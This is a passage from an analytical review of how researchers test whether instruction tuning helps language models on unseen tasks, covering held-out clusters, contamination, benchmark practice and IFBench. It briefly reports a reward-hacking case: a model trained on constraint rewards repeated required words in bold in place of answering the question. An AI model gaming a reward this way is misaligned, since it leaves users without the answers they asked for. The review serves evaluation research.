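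The other change is to compare models item by item. If one model alone is right on b items and the other alone is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose one model leads another by 11 items on CB. If they disagree on only those 11, the lead is 19.6 points with a standard error of 5.3. If they disagree on 31 items, with the first model right on 21 and the second on ten, the lead is the same but the standard error rises to 9.6. Both cases can produce the same two accuracies, so researchers need to publish each model's answer to each item. For a claim about new kinds of task, they should also recalculate the average leaving out each dataset in turn, then each cluster.

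### More clusters or more datasets

Wei and colleagues conclude that adding clusters to the tuning mixture improves performance on unseen tasks. Held-out scores showed no sign of levelling off by the seventh cluster. But Wei and colleagues added the clusters in decreasing order of how many datasets each contained. Each addition brought more datasets as well as a new kind of task, so the improvement could have come from either.

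The number of datasets evidently matters on its own, since adding more from the same seven clusters also raised held-out scores. The converse experiment, which would vary the number of clusters while keeping the number of datasets fixed, is missing. It could compare eight datasets from one cluster with two from each of four clusters and one from each of eight. Repeating it with different clusters would show whether the result depended on which ones were chosen. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which tuning cluster helped each held-out cluster most.

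Iyer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale and also began with the largest clusters. Their first four already contained 673 tasks. These are the average scores on the four fully held-out categories:

| Clusters in the mixture | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.4 | 71.9 |
| 16 | 51.0 | 71.9 |
| 64 | 52.1 | 71.2 |
| 93 | 54.5 | 70.7 |

Going from four clusters to 93 raised the average by about two points without examples and lowered it by about one point with five examples. The small rise combines two large changes that nearly cancel out, a gain of 19.8 points on grammar correction and a loss of 19.0 on word analogy.

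Over all 12 categories, including those from which the model had training data, the average score without examples rose from 42.2 to 44.7. As with CB, one entry accounts for most of the change. Toxic language detection rose from 36.4 to 61.6, perhaps because other toxic-language datasets were added to the mixture along the way. Without this category, the average rose by only 0.4 points.

In a separate experiment, Iyer and colleagues tuned on mixtures of 256 and 1,024 randomly chosen tasks, which scored 46.1 and 53.5 respectively on the same four held-out categories without examples. A mixture of 673 random tasks, spread over many more clusters than four, would probably have scored about 51. The four large clusters, which also contained 673 tasks, scored 52.4. This is a rough comparison between single tuning runs, but it gives no sign that concentrating the tasks in a few clusters lowered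 the score.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, ran the largest test of how the number of tuning tasks affects scores. They tuned five sizes of T5 on random selections from a collection of more than 1,800 tasks, starting with eight. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores on MMLU, which was not in the mixture, by roughly the same amount. Scores on tasks that were always in the mixture peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models.

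Random selection avoids adding the largest clusters first, but a larger random selection still covers more kinds of task. MMLU is also a narrow measure of generalisation, because all its questions are multiple choice. The mixture contained other question-answering datasets, so MMLU would not count as unseen under the cluster rule.

The number of tasks in a mixture is a poor measure of its quality. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on several collections. It scored 41.4% on MMLU without examples after tuning on FLAN's original 62 datasets, but 35.6% after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has more than 1,500 tasks. Format may explain some of the difference. Longpre and colleagues also warn against expecting gains from still more tasks without attention to their diversity and quality.

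Together, these experiments support adding tasks to a small mixture, but they do not show that the number of clusters has an independent effect.

### Whether tuning harms small models

Instruction tuning lowered the held-out scores of FLAN's models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but raised those of a T0 model with only 3 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small FLAN models' capacity.

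Webson and colleagues offer two explanations, which they leave for later work to test. The first is that the base models differ. T0's has an encoder-decoder architecture, in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer, and it was first trained to restore missing pieces of text, while FLAN's has a single part that predicts the next token. The second is that T0's prompts were more varied in length and style.

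The results for the 3-billion-parameter model are less uniform than the average suggests. Its median score was 6.7 to 36.2 points higher than that of the untuned 11-billion-parameter base model on five of the 11 held-out datasets. On the other six, it was within a point of the base model's score and still close to guessing. Two sentence-completion datasets, StoryCloze and COPA, account for about 60% of the total gain.

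Those two datasets point to another explanation, which neither study considers. Webson and colleagues gave their untuned model the same instructions as T0. Wei and colleagues gave theirs prompts written for GPT-3, which are easier for an untuned model to continue. Iyer and colleagues used similar prompts for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, before and after tuning, so their results help to show the effect:

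| Model | Prompts | StoryCloze | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5, 11B | T0's instructions (median) | 48.9 | 55.0 |
| T0, 3B | T0's instructions (median) | 85.1 | 74.9 |
| Untuned OPT, 1.3B | Adapted from GPT-3's | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| OPT-IML, 1.3B | Adapted from GPT-3's | 73.7 | 77.0 |

An untuned model less than half the size of the small T0 beat the small T0 on COPA when given suitable prompts. With such prompts, tuning OPT added nothing on either dataset. Much of the gain that Webson and colleagues measured could therefore come from a baseline that could not make use of instructions. FLAN's small models had to improve on a stronger baseline, and commonsense tasks like these made up one of the three held-out clusters in the FLAN experiment.

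Part of the difference also comes from the base models. The untuned T5 correctly predicted the last word of a LAMBADA passage only 10.7% of the time, even when given the same prompt and copy of the text as GPT-3. A GPT-3 model of similar size scored 72.5%, although its developers estimated that over half the test passages had been in its training data.

Over all 14 tasks in the OPT comparison, tuning raised the small model's average from 54.4% to 56.9% without examples in the prompt. CB, which rose 25 points (14 items), again accounted for most of the gain. Without CB, the average gain is 0.8 points, and removing RTE, the other NLI dataset, as well leaves a loss of 0.2 points. With 32 examples in the prompt, the average was 54.3% before tuning and 54.0% after. Since OPT has the same general architecture as FLAN's base model, these results are evidence against the idea that tuning must harm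 small models of that type, but they barely support a broad benefit.

In FLAN's tests, tuning hurt at 8 billion parameters and helped at 68 billion, with no sizes tested in between. Iyer and colleagues also object to this finding because tuning helped OPT-IML at both 30 and 175 billion parameters. Their results do not contradict it, since 30 billion lies in that untested range.

The capacity explanation has less support. In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, only the smallest T5 model reached its best MMLU score before the mixture included every task. The next size up, with roughly 250 million parameters, was still improving when all the tasks were included. If a model that small can benefit from more than 1,800 tasks, 40 tasks seem unlikely to exhaust the capacity of one with 8 billion parameters. The explanation could still hold for FLAN's architecture, which this experiment did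 not test.

Later results for small models of FLAN's type are mostly favourable, but they depend on the baseline in the same way. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gained a great deal in Kung and Peng's study, where the untuned model seldom gave an exact answer. The 3-billion-parameter Llama also gained a great deal on Munjal and colleagues' harder maths problems, though its developers did not hold maths out of its training. It is a separate question whether small models improve on new kinds of task by more than they would with a better prompt alone.

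FLAN's result for small models also came from a single choice of held-out clusters, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the clusters would have been better. A decisive experiment would tune a small model of each architecture on the same mixture, hold out each cluster in turn, and test the untuned versions with both instructions and GPT-3-style prompts.

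## Testing models whose training data are not controlled

To hold out a task cluster, researchers need to know what is in the training data and be able to remove part of it. Outsiders can do neither with the leading models of 2026, because the developers don't release the data. This was already common in 2024, when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues noted in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had released its post-training data (the data used after pretraining).

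Even a complete list of the training data would rarely reveal an unseen cluster, because a general-purpose chat model trains on nearly every kind of task that has an established dataset. A developer could create an unseen cluster by training a second version of the model without NLI, for example, but that would be very expensive for a test score.

Developers also shape their data with benchmarks in mind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of Qwen put instruction data into pretraining, those of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to look like question answering, and those of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their data mixtures partly by benchmark scores. Choosing mixtures this way lets benchmarks influence the training even if no benchmark question is in the data.

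The original test is still practical for small open models. In *ArgInstruct*, Stahl, Park and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for 105 tasks about arguments, such as finding the claims in a student essay. The tasks came from 30 datasets, and they kept nine of these for testing. They then used a language model to write about 52,000 more tasks about arguments, and tuned versions of Google's Gemma to specialise in such tasks. The specialised model beat several other instruction-tuned models on the unseen tasks. But those tasks were unseen only under the dataset rule, since the training and test datasets both include tasks that involve rating argument quality. Stahl and colleagues also had no control over Gemma's pretraining.

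### Seen questions and practised tasks

A model may have trained on the test questions themselves or on other questions of the same kind, much as a student may have seen the exam paper or practised on past papers. A held-out cluster test has to exclude both kinds of training.

Filtering mostly removes benchmark questions from the training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from Nvidia, describes a search of the post-training data for copies, paraphrases and translations of questions from 30 benchmarks. The developers found matches for 6.0% of the benchmark questions and removed the 20,671 training samples involved, about 0.09% of the data. The remaining data could still contain any amount of practice at the same tasks.

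Even filtering out seen questions is error-prone. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the first version of its developers' filter failed to remove matches with SQuADv2 and mishandled DROP because of how it processed the two datasets. Spiesberger and colleagues could look for what such filters had missed only because Olmo 3's training data is public.

### Datasets newer than the model

Even when a model's training data is secret, its cut-off date may be known, and a dataset published after that date should not be in the training data. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, used this to test 12 models, from the first GPT-3 to early open chat models, on 16 classification datasets. Of the 192 model-dataset pairs, 136 had a dataset published before the model's cut-off and 56 had a later one.

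For each combination, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. Models did so significantly more often on datasets released before their cut-off. Li and Flanigan also found no relationship between a dataset's release date and the accuracy of a model trained directly on it, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise because newer datasets are harder.

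They then set aside five of the 56 later combinations because the model could write examples of the task on request, which they took as a sign that the task was in its training data. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51.

The 51 combinations are too poor a sample to show that models of that period could do almost nothing they hadn't been trained on. Going by the listed cut-off dates, 28 of them involve four models whose data ended in 2020 or earlier. About 31 involve models with no instruction tuning, which often fail because they don't answer in the required form. Those models also can't follow a request to write examples, so that check could not have detected contamination in them.

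A comparison within the GPT-3 series is more convincing. From text-davinci-001 to its successor, text-davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised scores on both.

Direct inspection of the tuning data gave mixed results. The data for Vicuna, an open chat model, contained 33 examples of the task in RTE, an NLI dataset, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher on RTE than its base model. But Alpaca, tuned from the same base model, improved by 24.2% on the CREPE dataset with no examples of that task in its tuning data.

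In this kind of comparison, "unseen" means that the dataset was published after the model's data was collected. The model may still have been trained on the dataset's inputs. Researchers tested GPT-3 models on FOMC, a dataset about US monetary policy, before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those inputs in later updates. A new dataset can also test a familiar task. NLI4Wills, published in 2022, applies NLI to statements in legal wills, and a model trained on RTE would have been trained on NLI before NLI4Wills existed.

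These results are now of historical interest only, because they concern models far weaker than today's. The method still works for any model with a known training cut-off date, as long as people keep creating new datasets.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead assume that nobody can prevent developers from training on the test task, so they give every model the same training for that task before comparing them.

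They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare the two groups fairly, they fitted the equation

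A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of guessing. The constant c marks the point where models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

Next, they tuned every model on the same task data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, the data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 maths problems. The first two rows of the table show the result, in percentage points:

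| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same lead after tuning all models on the task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead of older models with task tuning over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same lead after tuning both groups on the task | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The adjustment removed 93% of the gap on MMLU and 97% on GSM8K. To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately gave some older models practice, which created a gap much like the real one. The adjustment removed that gap too (last two rows).

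Another experiment separates the effect of practice from that of memorising questions. Researchers usually score ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag by rank classification, without listing the options in the prompt. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by 1.2 points or less. When the models had to choose from listed options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions should have helped with both formats, so the newer models had probably just become better at multiple choice. Tuning all the models on the MMLU practice questions removed these leads as well.

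The study's results are consistent with progress, because it compares models at equal computation and newer models have often used more. Smaller models also caught up with larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after a similar amount of pretraining computation, and it takes much less computation to run. The adjustment can't separate the effects of deliberate practice from those of better general data that happened to teach the same skills. The models also date from before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so the gaps between current models may have other causes.

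### Potential and the model as released

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the adjustment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, including several NLI datasets. They tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set, producing 1,464 tuned models, and tested whether the model rankings were then similar across benchmarks.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For two benchmarks that rank the same models,

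τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of the same skill had ranked the untuned models quite differently.

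Part of this agreement seems to come from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted recent text from Wikipedia, arXiv and StackExchange before any task tuning. This ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after tuning, compared with only 0.51 for models that had already been instruction-tuned.

One objection is that this adjustment measures a model's potential and not the model that people use. Someone who pays for a chat model doesn't first tune it on 50,000 examples. If one developer has prepared its model well for maths and another hasn't, the adjustment removes a difference that matters to that person. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. But the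 actual results still show who ran fastest in Mexico City, just as unadjusted scores show which model does better without further tuning.

Zhang and colleagues accept the point. They recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use, and their own method for choosing which model to adapt. Their method can be hard to apply because many benchmarks no longer come with training data and some commercial providers make tuning difficult. The study covered no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

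The objection is more serious for the question behind held-out clusters, which is whether instruction tuning prepares a model for tasks it has not trained on. A method that trains every model on the test task can't measure this, because only the test questions are unseen.

### Tests the developers did not look at

Another approach restricts which test scores developers can see while they make decisions, rather than what goes into the training data. Lambert and colleagues used it for Tülu 3, a family of open models built by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. They chose their data and methods using one set of tests and did not look at the scores on a second set until the end. For most skills, each set had at least one test.

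This table shows how many points the models gained between the end of instruction tuning and the final version, after two more stages of training:

| Skill | Development test | 8B | 70B | Unseen test | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.3 | +4.2 | GPQA | +3.8 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | −1.9 | −0.7 | AGIEval | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| Maths | MATH | +12.2 | +9.3 | DeepMind Mathematics | +3.1 | +0.1 |
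| Coding | HumanEval | −2.3 | −0.5 | BigCodeBench | −4.1 | +9.4 |
| Output constraints | IFEval | +9.6 | +1.1 | IFEval-OOD | +6.7 | +1.0 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that their training generalises well, and average scores on the unseen evaluations rose for both model sizes. Maths is the clearest exception, which they attribute mainly to format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using it for DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their working and made the answers hard to extract. The coding results are noisy because the BigCodeBench subset has only 148 problems, so the smaller model's loss of 4.1 points amounts to six problems.

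The unseen tests also showed that synthetic tuning data, which had looked useful during development, improved the model's handling of familiar output constraints but not new ones. A language model wrote this data while taking on various personas, and some of it gave practice at constraints such as a word limit. Removing the synthetic data lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, which tests 25 types of constraint, from 72.8 to 53.6. On IFEval-OOD, which tests 52 other constraints, the score went from 17.6 to 18.0.

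The choice of tests can also change which model looks better. With safety excluded because the unseen set doesn't cover it, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 75.1 on the development tests, and Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 averaged 73.9. On the unseen tests, Tülu 3 scored 47.2 and Meta's model 51.3. Tülu 3's developers may have fitted their choices to the development tests, but Lambert and colleagues point out that they don't know whether Meta used any of the "unseen" tests when developing its model.

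"Unseen" therefore means that the developers did not use the test to make decisions, although they deliberately collected training data for the same skills. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on another open model, proposes that all developers should declare which tests they used during development and which they held back. This improvement would take little effort, but outsiders could not check a closed developer's declaration.

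### New constraints on the answer

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea behind IFEval-OOD into a larger benchmark, IFBench. Each prompt combines a real user's request with a constraint that a short program can check, such as "use at least five different person names" or "put an emoji at the end of every sentence". IFBench has 58 types of constraint, none of which appear in IFEval.

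IFEval had become a poor test of new constraints because developers trained for it. Pyatkin and colleagues cite Nvidia's report on an earlier model, Nemotron-4, whose developers built training data by attaching IFEval's types of constraint to synthetic instructions. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call this overfitting, but some of the gap must have another cause because they deliberately chose difficult constraints. For example, one requires the answer to contain two statements for every question.

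A better measure of generalisation comes from their training experiment. They took an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever a program confirmed that an answer met its constraints. The training constraints were IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, all different from those in IFBench:

| Test | Constraints in training? | Before | After |
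|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Yes | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, all | No | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, choice of words | No | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | No | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench, counting | No | 45.3 | 53.1 |

The model improved a lot on constraints it had not practised, so its training did transfer. But Pyatkin and colleagues had designed the new training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. IFBench tests those skills too, so the model had already practised the general skills that the unseen constraints required.

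Even changing the range of numbers between training and testing affected performance. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

The nearest equivalent to a held-out cluster was an experiment that removed one category of IFEval constraints at a time from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the overall IFEval score most, while removing letter-case or format constraints barely changed it. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the model already scored 94.2 on format before the training, compared with 68.6 on length, so training on format could add little.

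IFBench's constraints and the programs that check them have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists a top score of 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. Models have clearly improved at this kind of request, but current scores may not measure performance on unseen constraints.

### Reinforcement learning in one domain

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test of transfer, because researchers can train on one kind of task and measure what happens to the others. Lambert and colleagues trained their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, only on maths problems at this stage. Pyatkin and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model only on output constraints. These are the scores before and after:

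| Test | Trained on maths | Trained on output constraints |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 59.9 → 67.3 | not reported |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 94.2 → 95.5 | 84.3 → 83.2 |
| IFEval (output constraints) | 85.0 → 86.0 | 81.1 → 92.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 86.6 → 87.0 | 68.7 → 66.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 88.8 → 88.6 | 68.7 → 68.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 97.2 → 95.9 | not reported |
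| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 49.8 → 51.4 | 33.5 → 21.3 |

In both cases, the large gains were on the kind of task used in training. Training on maths changed the other scores by no more than two points, though the run lasted only 75 steps and several of those scores were already close to the maximum. Training on constraints lowered the chat score by 12 points.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the fall in the chat score to over-optimisation, because the reward program checked only the constraints. In one example, the prompt was a question about how a flower shop could maximise its profit, with certain words required in the answer. Instead of answering the question, the model repeated the required words in bold, over and over.

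They tried to fix this by adding a second reward for the general quality of the answer. The chat score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, only 4.5 points above its starting score. The two runs also differed in length and other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second reward. Still, it suggests that part of the original 19-point gain on unseen constraints came from learning to put the constraint ahead of the task.

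The same training also produced a narrow model when it started from a base model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 53.7 on IFBench, higher than the Tülu model, but only 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of any other post-training.

The label "unseen" is least justified in experiments that start from a model with full post-training. Both Tülu models had already gone through instruction tuning on maths, code and chat. The held-out domains were missing only from the last stage of training, so the results show how that stage affects existing skills, not whether a model can acquire an unfamiliar one.

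### Worn-out, private and newly written tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected test can stop being useful. Models try to fix reported faults in open-source software, and each project's tests check whether the fixes work. Epoch AI (September 2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

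These two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one solution, a model that has memorised that solution has an advantage over a model that works out a different, equally good one. As scores approach the maximum, more of the remaining difference between models may come from these faults.

One response is to keep the test private. Artificial Analysis describes two such benchmarks. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 coding tasks, judged by whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, and a legal benchmark from the company Harvey has 120 tasks in 24 areas of practice. "Unseen" here means that the tasks are not public. A model may still have been trained on the code that FrontierCode's tasks involve, because they use real open-source projects that anyone can download. Testing a closed model also usually involves sending the tasks to its developer's servers, which is how FOMC may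 have leaked, so secrecy depends on what the developer does with them.

Another response is to keep adding new questions, as LiveCodeBench does with problems from programming competitions. This has the same strength as Li and Flanigan's method, since a problem can't be in data collected before it existed, and the same weakness, since developers train heavily for competition programming. A new problem can also closely resemble an old one.

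*GDPevo* (2026) goes further by controlling how the training tasks relate to the test tasks. It is a benchmark for AI agents that are meant to improve with experience, and has 24 groups of business tasks. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks in the same invented business setting. The rules of the business are spread across the training tasks, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. In a made-up example, one training task might reveal that orders above a certain value need approval and another that foreign orders incur a fee, while the test task involves a large foreign order.

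For each scored part of a test task, the designers specify which training tasks contain the relevant knowledge, what should carry over and what changes. They do this because an agent can improve by copying if the training tasks demonstrate the whole test procedure. There is also a problem if the two sets have nothing in common, since the agent then has nothing useful to learn and its failure to improve is not evidence about the agent.

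FLAN faced the same choice about how closely related a training cluster could be to a held-out one, but had to use datasets that others had made. In GDPevo, "unseen" means a new combination of rules that the agent has met separately. Handling such combinations is a narrower ability than doing a new kind of task, but researchers can test it without knowing everything in the model's earlier training, provided that the business rules are new to the model.
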